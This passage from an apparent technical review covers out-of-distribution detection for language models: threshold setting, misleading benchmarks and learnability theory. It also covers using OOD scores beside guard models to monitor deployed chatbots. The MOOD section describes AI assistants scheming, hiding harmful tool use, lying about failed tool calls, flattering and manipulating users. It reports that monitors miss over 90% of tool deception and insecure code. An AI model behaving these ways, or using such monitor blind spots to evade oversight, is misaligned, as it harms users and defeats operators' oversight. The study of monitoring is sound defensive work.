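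These texts must be new to the detector, because it fits its own reference texts too well. In a nearest-neighbour detector, for example, every reference text is its own nearest neighbour, at distance 0. The Mahalanobis distance has a milder form of this problem, because the reference texts determine the mean and covariance. A threshold based on the reference texts' scores would be too low, and the detector would flag too many new texts.

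The number of held-out texts limits how strict the threshold can be. With 2,160 conversations and a target of 1%, the actual false positive rate could fall between about 0.6% and 1.4% by chance alone. At a target of 0.1%, the threshold would depend on the two highest-scoring conversations.

Suresh and colleagues use a variant that needs fewer texts. They compute the mean and standard deviation of the SAE energy score on normal texts and set the threshold a few standard deviations above the mean. They tested this on the small model trained on children's stories, with typos in 80% of the words of the altered stories. The last column gives the share of clean stories that would pass if their scores followed a normal distribution exactly:

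| Threshold above the mean | Clean stories that pass | Altered stories flagged | Clean stories expected to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 70.3% | 100.0% | 69.1% |
| 1.0 | 85.2% | 100.0% | 84.1% |
| 1.5 | 93.3% | 100.0% | 93.3% |
| 2.0 | 97.7% | 99.8% | 97.7% |
| 2.5 | 99.1% | 98.2% | 99.4% |
| 3.0 | 99.8% | 88.6% | 99.9% |

A threshold two standard deviations above the mean works best here, passing 97.7% of clean stories and flagging 99.8% of altered ones. The normal distribution predicts the false-positive rate well up to that point, but at 2.5 standard deviations the detector flags 0.9% of clean stories instead of the expected 0.6%. Such gaps matter most at strict thresholds, so counting false positives on held-out texts is safer when there are enough of them.

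The best threshold depends on the shift, as Suresh and colleagues note. With typos in only 20% of words, the energy score's AUROC was 0.815. If clean and altered stories had normally distributed scores with the same spread, the average altered story would score about 1.3 standard deviations above the clean mean. The threshold of two standard deviations would catch about 23% of altered stories. With equal numbers of clean and altered stories, the most accurate threshold would be about 0.6 standard deviations above the clean mean, which would catch 74% of altered stories and flag 26% of clean ones. An operator who doesn't know which shift to expect can't use accuracy to choose between these thresholds, and can only decide how many false flags to accept.

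### Why tuning on known OOD examples spoils the test

If a tester uses OOD examples to choose the threshold, the layer or other settings, and then tests on the same kind of example, the test measures performance on a shift the tester already knew about. For example, the threshold of two standard deviations looks ideal because the table includes the altered stories. A tester with only the clean stories would have no reason to prefer 2.0 to 2.5.

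Training on known OOD examples may help a classifier recognize only some kinds of OOD input. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with a third class, for OOD images, that contained cups and skyscrapers. The classifier then recognized bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like the normal classes.

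Tuning can also reverse a comparison between detectors. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared the Mahalanobis distance with a simpler distance of their own that needs no covariance matrix. They used 16 pairs of image datasets and only a tenth of the usual training data. The simpler distance won on 10 pairs. After they tuned the Mahalanobis detector on OOD images, the Mahalanobis distance won on 10 pairs.

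A fairer test uses one kind of OOD text to tune the detector and other kinds to evaluate it. For example, the tester could use samples of computer code to choose the layer, then test the detector on legal contracts. The tester also has to check that the kinds don't overlap. Feng and colleagues used a language model to search samples of their training data for the failures they had withheld. The model usually flagged less than 1% of conversations, and most of those were false positives.

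### Rare events and false flags

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations, of which 100 are bad in a way the operator wants to catch. A detector with 50% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 50 of the bad conversations and about 10,000 of the others, so only about one flag in 200 is correct. If a person needs three minutes to check each flag, finding one bad conversation takes about ten hours.

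The same result follows from multiplying odds. Before any flag, the odds that a conversation is bad are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies them by recall divided by the false positive rate, here 0.5 / 0.01 = 50, which gives about 1 to 200. Better recall can at most double these odds, so even a detector that caught all 100 bad conversations would be right only once in about 100 flags. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would help more, making one flag in 21 correct even with recall still at 50%.

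For half the flags to be correct at 50% recall, the false positive rate would have to be 0.005%, or one normal conversation in 20,000. If normal and bad conversations had Gaussian scores with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.95 would be enough for 50% recall at a false positive rate of 1%, but a rate of 0.005% would require an AUROC of 0.997. Such a low rate would also be hard to verify. To be 95% confident that it is no higher than 0.005%, a tester would need about 60,000 normal conversations without a false flag.

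These figures also assume that the normal conversations resemble the held-out ones. Feng and colleagues' monitor at first flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili, so if it made up 1% of the traffic, the number of false flags would almost double.

### How benchmarks mislead

Far-OOD texts can make almost any detector look good. The results of Hofmann and colleagues for Pythia-160M, with its pretraining corpus as the reference set, show how much depends on the test set. The AUROCs were as follows:

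| OOD test set | Perplexity | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.815 |
| Covid | 0.895 | 0.755 | 0.706 |
| Clinical | 0.859 | 0.757 | 0.756 |
| 4chan | 0.651 | 0.353 | 0.393 |
| Reports | 0.483 | 0.547 | 0.594 |

The Mahalanobis distance was nearly perfect at detecting Twitter posts but worse than guessing on 4chan posts, so a tester who used only one of these datasets would misjudge it. The ranking of the scores also reverses between Twitter and Reports. On 4chan posts, which detector looks better depends on the measure. AP-OOD, the detector with learned token weights, had a much higher AUROC than perplexity (0.880 against 0.651), but at the threshold that accepted 95% of normal texts, it let through more of the 4chan posts (88.3% against 72.7%).

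Tajwar and colleagues found the same inconsistency with images. None of the methods they tested beat any other on all 16 pairs of datasets. The Mahalanobis distance beat the confidence-based score ODIN on 12 pairs with the full training data but on only 3 with a tenth of it, probably because a covariance matrix is hard to estimate from few examples.

They also built two toy datasets to show that neither confidence nor distance is better in general. In one, the OOD points lie far from all the normal points and far from the boundary between the two normal classes. The classifier is very confident about them, so confidence has an AUROC of 0, while distance to the nearest normal point has an AUROC of 1.0. In the other, the OOD points lie near the boundary, next to a few stray normal points. Here confidence has an AUROC of 1.0 and distance only 0.325. On large language models, the ranking of the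 likelihood ratio and the layer-transition score similarly reversed between newsgroup posts and news items.

Benchmark labels can also be unsuitable for testing a detector, as in AG News. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* examines the technology items that a detector fitted on business news rated as most normal. Most were about earnings and markets, such as a report that Intel had posted higher profit and sales. A detector fitted on technology news likewise accepted a business item about Cingular's plans to upgrade its wireless data network. The benchmark counts both results as errors, although an editor might have filed either item under either subject.

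Shaheen and Mendelson selected the items with the lowest scores, so their case study cannot show how common such overlap is. But even a little overlap would distort the results. Suppose that 10% of the items labelled OOD are indistinguishable from normal ones, and that the detector separates the rest perfectly. Its AUROC would be 0.95. To catch 95% of the items labelled OOD, it would have to flag half of the indistinguishable ones and therefore half of the normal items, so its measured false positive rate would be 50%.

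A more serious mistake is to leave the supposed OOD class in the reference set. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a test on scanned documents that counted memos as OOD, although both the model's training data and the detector's reference set contained memos. One detector correctly scored memos as familiar, so its AUROC was 0.326. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

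An AUROC far below 0.5 is therefore a reason to check the benchmark before rejecting the detector. Balachandran proposes a more specific warning sign, in which a classifier trained with labels separates the two groups almost perfectly but no detector fitted only on normal data exceeds 0.65. It appeared in 18 of 20 deliberately contaminated tests and in only one of 32 clean ones. It also appeared in one of 24 standard pairs of image datasets, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which is hard but not contaminated.

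OOD test sets can also be contaminated with normal content. Balachandran cites Bitterwolf and colleagues, who found that in some OOD test sets for ImageNet, more than half the images showed objects from the normal classes.

### Do the scores answer the right question?

Li and colleagues make the more fundamental objection that confidence and distance-based scores don't directly measure whether an input comes from a different distribution, which is what an OOD detector should determine. Confidence scores measure how unsure the model is about which class to choose, and distance-based scores measure how far the input's activations are from those seen in training. Uncertainty and distance often indicate correctly whether an input is OOD, but Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment of the score can remove the errors that occur when they don't.

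Their simplest example is a classifier trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, with an accuracy of 95%. The OOD images are dogs. The classifier can tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without using features that distinguish cats from dogs, so its activations for cats and dogs almost completely overlap. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Confidence can fail in the same way. A classifier trained on cars and trucks was as confident that dogs were trucks as it was about real trucks.

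Confidence-based detectors can also mistake ambiguous normal inputs for OOD ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and so have more than one correct label. Models are less confident about these images than about other normal ones, and confidence-based scores separated them from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" on four ImageNet models to measure how much information the models' activations contain about whether an input is OOD. The oracle is a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of both normal and OOD activations, which a real detector never has. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate the two groups on the harder OOD datasets. The researchers call the remaining error irreducible for any score based on those activations.

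The oracle is a linear classifier, so it can only draw a flat boundary. If OOD points surrounded the normal ones on all sides, it would fail, while measuring distance from the mean would succeed. With hundreds of coordinates, a linear classifier is usually a good test of what the activations contain, but it does not set a strict limit on what a detector can find in them.

In the second part of the experiment, the researchers measured how much worse a detector performs when the directions that matter are unknown. They found the directions in which the combined normal and OOD activations varied most, and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

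A real detector cannot choose the best directions this way, because they depend on the OOD data. The 32 directions that helped most with one OOD dataset made detection worse on two others, which is strong evidence that tuning on one shift can harm detection of another. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which is meant to discount irrelevant directions using normal data alone, gave the vision transformers little or no improvement.

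### Larger models and generative models

Larger models reduce these errors but don't eliminate them. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of normal images, softmax confidence with a small network also accepted 83.2% of the images in a near-OOD dataset, compared with 56.2% for a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data. Even with the large model, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect, and all six detectors did worse than the oracle.

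Pretraining data mattered as well as size. Some of the best models were pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet that included the OOD categories, then fine-tuned on the normal ones. Their AUROCs were much higher than those of other models with similar accuracy, evidently because broad pretraining had given them features for the OOD images too.

Generative models don't need class labels, but Li and colleagues argue that they don't estimate the probability that an input is OOD. They estimate p(x), the density of an input x under the in-distribution data. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is OOD depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), so p(x) alone does not determine it.

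A model can fit normal data better than another model and still be worse at detecting OOD data. Suppose one-dimensional normal data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD data follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A model that fits the normal data perfectly scores each point by its distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model with the same variance but a mean far below 0 fits the normal data badly, but it ranks larger numbers as less normal. Its AUROC is 0.921 because the OOD points tend to be larger. This advantage depends on knowing that they are larger. If the OOD mean were −2, the badly fitted model would have an AUROC of 0.079.

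Density also depends on distinctions the user may not care about. Suppose half of a collection of pet pictures are dogs of 1,000 breeds and half are cats of 10 breeds, with all breeds equally common within their species. A model that tracks breeds gives each dog breed a probability of 0.05% and each cat breed 5%, so it treats every dog as 100 times less likely than every cat. Measuring typicality instead doesn't avoid the problem, because typicality depends on which property one measures. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, the centre is highly atypical in its length but perfectly typical in the average of its coordinates.

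These arguments count against perplexity more than against the likelihood ratio. The ratio has the form that Bayes' rule requires, even if the base model sometimes estimates p(x | OOD) poorly.

### From image classifiers to language models and SAEs

Li and colleagues include one test on text, using BART, an older language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The OOD texts were sentence pairs based on image captions, and pairs of questions and Wikipedia sentences. With a threshold that accepted 95% of normal pairs, at least 95.0% of the caption pairs were also accepted under every confidence score, which is no better than guessing. For the question pairs, the share was 82.6% to 88.4%.

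This shows that confidence can fail as a detector on text, but BART was still acting as a three-class classifier. The caption pairs also pose the same task as the training data, in a different style. If BART classified them correctly, its confidence was justified, and failing to flag them did no harm.

The dog example applies less well to a generative language model. The image classifier ignored the difference between cats and dogs because it did not need that difference to separate its three classes. A model that predicts the next word in all kinds of text has to represent far more distinctions, which is consistent with the strong results of distance-based scores on frozen models. Fine-tuning on a narrow task could still remove some of these distinctions.

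The problem of irrelevant directions probably carries over. Balachandran fine-tuned RoBERTa on newsgroup posts with one group left out, then used that group as OOD. For the group on Macintosh hardware, every detector fitted only on normal posts had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.60. A linear classifier trained with labels reached 0.882, using measurements of how the model's activations changed when parts of the model were disabled. The model therefore contained much of the needed information, but the detectors failed to isolate it. The gap was smaller for the memos once they were properly excluded, with the best detector reaching 0.937 and the classifier 0.985.

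An SAE cannot restore a distinction that the activation lacks, but it might help a detector find the relevant directions if a shift shows up in a few clear features. However, the energy score measures whether an activation needs unusual features or is hard to reconstruct. It gives more weight to rare features, which may not be relevant.

An SAE can also make detection harder by merging inputs that the model distinguishes. This may explain why the layer-transition score had a lower AUROC than the likelihood ratio on CLINC150, which contains many request types. A tester could check this by training the same linear oracle on raw activations and on SAE features. A lower AUROC for the features would indicate that the SAE had lost or obscured the difference between the inputs.

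The objection is therefore weaker for language models than for small classifiers, but it still limits what a test can prove. A score that measures how unusual an activation is may work well on many distribution shifts and fail on another.

### When OOD detection can be learned at all

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether more normal data can guarantee a good detector. They call OOD detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on normal examples, approaches the lowest error its model allows as the number of examples grows. The algorithm must do this for every pair of normal and OOD distributions in a stated family. Fang and Li (2024) extended the theory to the usual evaluation measures in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*.

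If the family includes all possible pairs of normal and OOD distributions, OOD detection is not learnable with any useful model. One reason is that the two distributions can overlap, so the same text can come from either. Suppose the message "Please check this" makes up 2% of normal requests and 4% of OOD requests. Flagging it reduces the total number of errors only if more than a third of all requests are OOD. But neither the 4% nor the share of OOD requests can be estimated from normal examples alone, however many are available. Near-OOD texts often overlap with normal ones in this way, so Fang and colleagues warn that near-OOD detection may not be learnable.

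Even if normal and OOD inputs never overlap, a detector may be unable to learn to tell them apart. Any finite sample leaves gaps between the examples, and the inputs in a gap could be normal or OOD. Fang and colleagues proved that, for detectors based on standard neural networks, the task without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. If it is, a sufficiently large network can learn the task.

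Text technically meets this condition, because a model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 texts of just ten tokens, so a guarantee that depends on covering the set of possible texts has no practical value.

Under more realistic conditions, where there are only finitely many possible normal distributions and the inputs are bounded, the task is learnable exactly when, for each normal distribution, a single rule can come as close as desired to the lowest possible error both on normal inputs and on every kind of OOD input that could accompany them. A bank's assistant would fail this compatibility condition if one possible OOD source sent requests identical to those of real customers.

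A clear gap between normal and OOD inputs also helps. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that a detector can succeed if every OOD input is more than some known distance τ from every possible normal input. Their method is in effect a nearest-neighbour detector that accepts an input only if it lies within τ of a normal example. No OOD input ever passes, and false positives become rare as the examples fill in the normal region. If the normal region also has a known maximum size, one can work out in advance how many examples are enough.

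They proved that without such a gap, OOD detection can be impossible even if normal and OOD inputs never overlap and the detector may use any rule. This disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The task becomes learnable if one of the two distributions is assumed to have a sufficiently smooth density.

These theorems concern the worst case in each family, so a detector can still do well on particular datasets. But every positive result assumes something about the OOD inputs or how they relate to normal ones, and testing on held-out normal texts cannot confirm that assumption. Testing on those texts can establish the detector's false positive rate on similar traffic, but its recall is known only for the kinds of OOD text included in the test.

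## Using a detector in a deployed system

An operator can use an OOD score alongside a safety classifier to find harmful conversations, or to decide when a model should withhold its answer. In both uses, the operator wants to detect harm or poor quality rather than unfamiliar text itself.

### The MOOD benchmark

A guard model may miss kinds of failure that its training examples don't include. This is hard to measure with existing guard models, because their developers have trained them on most known failures. Feng and colleagues therefore built a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) with a deliberately narrow training set, and trained their own guard models on that set.

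The user prompts came from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations for training helpful and harmless assistants. One language model wrote answers with a chosen level of harmful intent, and another graded how harmful they were. The grades divided the 85,164 conversations into safe and unsafe. The researchers kept seven kinds of failure out of this set and used them only for testing:

| Failure | What the assistant does | Conversations |
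|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 583 |
| Missing tools | Calls a tool that doesn't exist, or reports success after a call failed | 1,458 |
| Hidden tool use | Takes a harmful action, such as emailing the user's data to someone, without mentioning it | 1,488 |
| Insecure code | Writes a program with a security flaw | 1,998 |
| Scheming | Reveals a harmful hidden aim in its written reasoning | 1,006 |
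| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user instead of answering truthfully | 2,203 |
| Controlling | Subtly pushes the user towards harmful behaviour | 1,499 |

In the first four sets the prompts are unusual too. In the last three, only the responses are.

The monitor adds the two scores:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x)

The weight λ is necessary because the scores have different scales. Mahalanobis distances are typically between 50 and 100, while the guard model's outputs are much smaller. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 5. A conversation with a guard score of −2 and a distance of 60 gets a total of 4 and passes. A conversation with the same guard score and a distance of 80 gets a total of 6, so the monitor flags it.

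A larger λ gives the detector more influence, so Feng and colleagues chose the largest value that did not lower the monitor's recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. This choice requires no OOD examples. They then set the threshold to give a false positive rate of 1% on familiar safe conversations.

### What the detectors add

With Gemma 2 9B as the underlying model, the monitors flagged these shares of unsafe conversations:

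| Test set | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
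| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven unseen failures | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The paper's headline averages, 38.8% and 45.7%, include the familiar unsafe conversations. On the seven unseen failures alone, the two detectors together raise recall from 31.3% to 39.2%. The gain is useful but comes entirely from four of the seven. On insecure code and both kinds of tool deception, every monitor in the table misses more than 90% of the failures.

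The gain also depends on the threshold. Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised average recall from 44.1% to 56.3% at a false positive rate of 2%, but only from 33.7% to 34.9% at 0.5%. Harmful conversations are rare in most services, so operators need low false positive rates, where the detector helped least. Small differences deserve little weight because the paper reports the Mahalanobis monitor's recall at a 1% false positive rate as 43.1% in its comparison of thresholds and 44.8% in its main results.

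The average recall of 44.8% comes from using the last token's activation in the fine-tuned guard model. When Feng and colleagues averaged the activations of all tokens, or used the model before fine-tuning, average recall was between 39.3% and 40.6%, hardly better than the guard model alone. They suggest that fine-tuning concentrates information about safety in the last token, because the classifier uses that token to produce its answer. But they compared these versions on the same unseen failures used for the main results. If they chose the version on that basis, the 44.8% is somewhat optimistic.

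They also tried taking the highest score from five guard models, hoping the models would disagree about unfamiliar conversations. The models mostly agreed, and average recall was 37.1%, slightly lower than with one model.

### Which failures each score catches

Perplexity helps most when a failure affects many tokens. A sycophantic answer is flattering throughout, and perplexity raised recall on sycophancy by 8.7 points, compared with 3.9 for the Mahalanobis distance. A lie about a failed tool call may affect only one sentence, so averaging over all tokens dilutes its effect on the score.

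Adding perplexity to the guard score reduced recall on hidden tool use from 2.8% to 0.1%. Dilution does not fully explain this drop. Another likely reason is that adding a second score raises the threshold. Some safe conversations have high perplexity, so the threshold must be higher to flag only 1% of safe conversations. A failure with ordinary perplexity then needs a higher guard score to be detected.

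To understand the Mahalanobis distance, Feng and colleagues plotted activations from a Qwen2.5 32B guard model along the two directions in which the activations varied most. Familiar conversations lay roughly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling answers lay near the same line, and the distance improved recall on them only a little. Insecure code and tool deception lay far from it, and recall on them improved most in relative terms.

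Those improvements were tiny in absolute terms. Recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, so the system still missed nearly all of it. The activations of insecure code look unusual in the plot, but the combined score rarely reaches the threshold. The guard model may rate such code as so safe that the permitted λ cannot make up the difference.

### Larger models and more varied training data

For the Qwen2.5 family, average recall improved with model size. The guard model alone reached 29.3% with 1.5 billion parameters, 32.0% with 7 billion and 36.0% with 32 billion. Adding both detectors to the smallest model raised its recall to 36.7%, slightly above that of the largest guard model alone. The perplexity detector is a second fine-tuned model, but running it alongside the small guard model still takes much less compute than running the large one. However, the large guard model had higher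 recall on familiar failures, at 88.6% compared with 84.2% for the small model with both detectors.

The Gemma results are less regular. With both detectors, average recall was 34.8% for the 2B model, 45.7% for 9B and 40.8% for 27B. At 27B, using both detectors added only 0.4 points. Feng and colleagues suspect that the largest model needed different training settings. Until someone tests this, their expectation that the improvement would continue in much larger models is based mainly on results from three sizes of Qwen.

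A developer might instead train the guard model on more kinds of failure. To test this, Feng and colleagues trained a classifier on the original data plus six of the seven failures, then tested it on the seventh. They compared it with six separate classifiers, each trained on one additional failure, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. If the single classifier did better, variety itself would have helped, and not just one closely related failure. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, with the earlier monitor for comparison:

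| Unseen failure | Guard model with both detectors | Any of six classifiers | One classifier trained on six failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 70.0% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.7% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.2% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 51.4% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 59.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 89.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

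Feng and colleagues conclude that using a variety of classifiers helps with some failures, such as scheming and hidden tool use, but not reliably. Their comparison puts the single classifier at a disadvantage, because six classifiers with a false positive rate of 1% each can together flag up to 6% of safe conversations.

On average, the classifier trained on six types of failure caught 51.8% of examples of the seventh, while the original guard model with both OOD detectors caught 39.2%. Much of the difference comes from the two kinds of tool deception, which resemble each other. Without them, the averages are 58.3% and 54.3%, and the remaining gap comes from scheming. A developer with examples of many types of failure should therefore train on them first. Adding the detectors may still improve such a classifier, since they did better on jailbreaks, but the combination needs to be tested.

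### The cost in harmless conversations

The 500 harmless Swahili conversations show how many false flags each monitor raises on an unfamiliar kind of safe traffic:

| Monitor | Average recall | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With a language model's stated uncertainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
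| With perplexity and Mahalanobis | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis and 20 Swahili conversations in its reference set | 44.8% | 7.6% |

Perplexity raises recall by about 70% as much as the Mahalanobis distance does, with about a ninth as many false flags, so it is the safer choice for an operator who doesn't yet know what kinds of harmless traffic to expect. The second row uses a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, which estimates its certainty that a conversation is acceptable. This seems to raise recall with little downside, but the same method slightly lowered recall with the smallest Qwen model.

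Feng and colleagues argue that developers can easily remove false positives by adding harmless examples to the reference set, as the team did with 20 examples in Swahili. It is surprising that so few were enough. If a reference set has 60,000 conversations and a new group lies at a squared Mahalanobis distance of 300, adding 20 members of the group lowers that distance only to about 273. Perhaps the team's reference set was smaller, or the Swahili conversations were only just above the threshold. Operators should check the effect on their own data before relying on so few examples.

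None of the seven failures is in Swahili, so the unchanged recall of 44.8% does not measure how well the monitor catches harmful conversations in that language. Once Swahili counts as normal, the monitor depends mostly on the guard model to recognize harmful Swahili conversations. The guard model flagged no harmless Swahili, which could mean it understands the language well or rarely flags anything in it. The Kenyan news service would need harmful examples in Swahili to find out.

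### Modelling only safe text

Trust The Typical, a method by Ganguly and colleagues, learns only from safe text and uses no safety classifier. It therefore needs no list of harms, and in principle new kinds of harm cannot make it outdated.

The method turns each text into three vectors, using three ready-made embedding models (networks that place texts with similar meanings close together). It then computes four measures for each vector. For the first two, it draws a neighbourhood around every reference text and records whether the new text falls inside any of them, and how many. For the other two, it draws a neighbourhood around the new text, large enough to include its nearest neighbours among the other new texts, and records whether any reference texts fall inside, and how many. A simple statistical model, fitted to these 12 numbers for safe texts, then gives the score.

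The second pair of measures depends on which other new texts the detector scores at the same time. Adding this pair to the first reduced the share of safe texts wrongly flagged from 20%–35% to about 1%–2%, when the detector caught 95% of harmful texts. In a live service, nearly all the other new texts would be harmless, so a harmful text might have very different neighbours than in a benchmark, and the low false positive rates may not carry over.

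The method worked less well on jailbreaks and direct requests for harm than on offensive language. At the threshold that caught 95% of harmful prompts, the better of its two versions flagged 15.8% of safe prompts on the benchmark AdvBench, 45.4% on JailbreakBench and 58.5% on HarmBench. On HarmBench, a version of Meta's guard model Llama Guard flagged only 36.0% of safe prompts. Attackers who know a detector is in use may also adapt to it, so results on a fixed collection of attacks probably overstate its recall in practice.

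Ganguly and colleagues also tested their detector on OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that safety systems often refuse by mistake. One version of the detector flagged 22.2% of them, compared with 14.8% for Llama Guard. The detector had been fitted on 3,500 harmless prompts from the same benchmark. A deployed detector would have this advantage only if its operator had collected similar prompts.

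On HH-RLHF, neither Ganguly and colleagues' method nor any other they tried did much better than guessing at separating the preferred answers from the rejected ones. The two answers to a prompt often differ by only a few words, and many of the preferred ones contain profanity. They conclude that the method works only if the reference set represents safe use and harmful text lies outside it. By contrast, the method had an AUROC of 0.98 on 46 harmful requests phrased as a student's questions. However, the safe prompts came from a different collection, which may have made the task easier.

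These results are hard to compare with MOOD, which fixes the false positive rate at 1% and lets recall vary. But they give a developer little reason to discard a guard model. Examples of known harms are useful when harmful and harmless texts look alike, and a score fitted only on safe text cannot use those examples.

### Declining to answer

An operator may also want to withhold a model's output when it is probably poor. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) called this selective generation in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. The system estimates the quality of each output and withholds the worst, either by hiding the text or by switching off the feature for that document.

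They tested it on a Google summarizer fine-tuned on BBC articles and on an English–French translator. Their detector uses the relative Mahalanobis distance but needs no class labels. It subtracts the distance to a broad collection of web text from the distance to the training data:

s(x) = d²_training(x) − d²_web(x)

A positive score means that a text resembles general web text more than it resembles the training data. One version of the score uses activations from the input, and another uses activations from the output.

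The output version detected unfamiliar texts with an AUROC of 0.958 for articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* and 0.998 for chat dialogues, compared with 0.424 and 0.851 when using the perplexity of the summaries. But the operator wants to know which summaries are bad, so Ren and colleagues asked people to rate summaries of 100 texts from each of four collections: BBC articles, CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, informal stories from Reddit, and chat dialogues.

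They compared each score with the ratings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Positive values here mean that a score correctly indicates lower quality:

| Score | BBC articles only | All four collections |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance of the output | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Both combined | 0.250 | 0.415 |

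On BBC articles alone, the distance ranked summaries by quality barely better than chance. Its τ was 0.053, which means that, ignoring ties, it ordered about 53% of pairs correctly. These articles were all similar to the training data, so the distance could not separate the better summaries from the worse ones. When the other collections were included, the distance became a better score than perplexity, largely because the summarizer did worse on the collections least like its training data. Perplexity was weak on less familiar text, and its τ fell to 0.068 on chat dialogues alone.

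The combined score adds a text's percentile ranks for perplexity and distance. A summary at the 30th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for distance scores 120, so the system withholds it before one at the 60th and 40th, which scores 100. When Ren and colleagues withheld summaries in this order, those of Reddit stories and chat dialogues were the first to be removed. Nearly all the summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles remained until the system had withheld about 30% of all summaries. A detector that blocked every OOD article would have discarded many acceptable summaries of these news articles.

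The translator is an even clearer case of a model handling unfamiliar text well. Legal documents came from a different collection than the training data but shared much of its vocabulary, and the translator did better on them than on the other outside collections. The distance also worked less well for deciding which translations to withhold. It beat perplexity only when the system withheld more than 65% of them, which few services would accept. The combination was again best overall, with a τ of 0.361 against 0.286 for perplexity.

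### Hallucination as an OOD problem

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) use the term for any incorrect answer, including arithmetic mistakes. They adapt two OOD scores from image classifiers by treating next-token prediction as classification, with each token in the vocabulary as a class.

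The more accurate of the two, fDBD, measures how close the model was to choosing a different token. A token's logit is the product of the final activation z and that token's weight vector w, plus a constant that is zero in many models. The distance from z to the point where a rival token c would draw level with the leading token ĉ is then

D(z, c) = (logit of ĉ − logit of c) / ‖w_ĉ − w_c‖

If the logits are 12 and 9 and the two weight vectors are 1.5 apart, the distance is 3 / 1.5 = 2. The method divides this by the distance of z from the average training activation, then averages over the highest-scoring alternative tokens and over all tokens in the answer. Small values suggest a hallucination.

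Nobody outside the developer can compute the average training activation, so Liu and colleagues replace it with the point at which all tokens have logits as equal as possible. For Llama 3.2 3B, this point is the origin. They also tested the simpler of their two scores with an average computed from training questions for the same benchmark. The AUROC was 0.628 with that average and 0.661 with the origin.

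A score that works better without reference texts measures how decisively the model chose each token, not how far a text lies from a reference set. Perplexity and confidence also measure this, but in a different way. The name "OOD detection" therefore describes the method's origin better than its function here.

Liu and colleagues' scores modestly improve on other measures of uncertainty. In tests of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B on one set of common-sense questions and two sets of maths problems, the scores separated wrong from right answers with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78, compared with 0.62 to 0.73 for perplexity. They also mostly outperformed methods that generate several answers and check whether these agree, although the comparison used only three answers per question. The advantage can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long.

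Averaging token entropy over the whole answer may hide a few very uncertain tokens that could reveal an error. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) instead uses the full distribution of token entropies, including its extremes. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, its score performed best among methods that need only one answer and the token logits, and was statistically indistinguishable from methods that need several answers.

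These scores complement a distance from a reference set. If a bank's assistant gets a routine question about interest wrong, only a measure of uncertainty might catch the error. But only a comparison with the bank's usual requests would show that a request for a sonnet was out of place if the assistant answered it fluently and confidently.

### Responding to a flag

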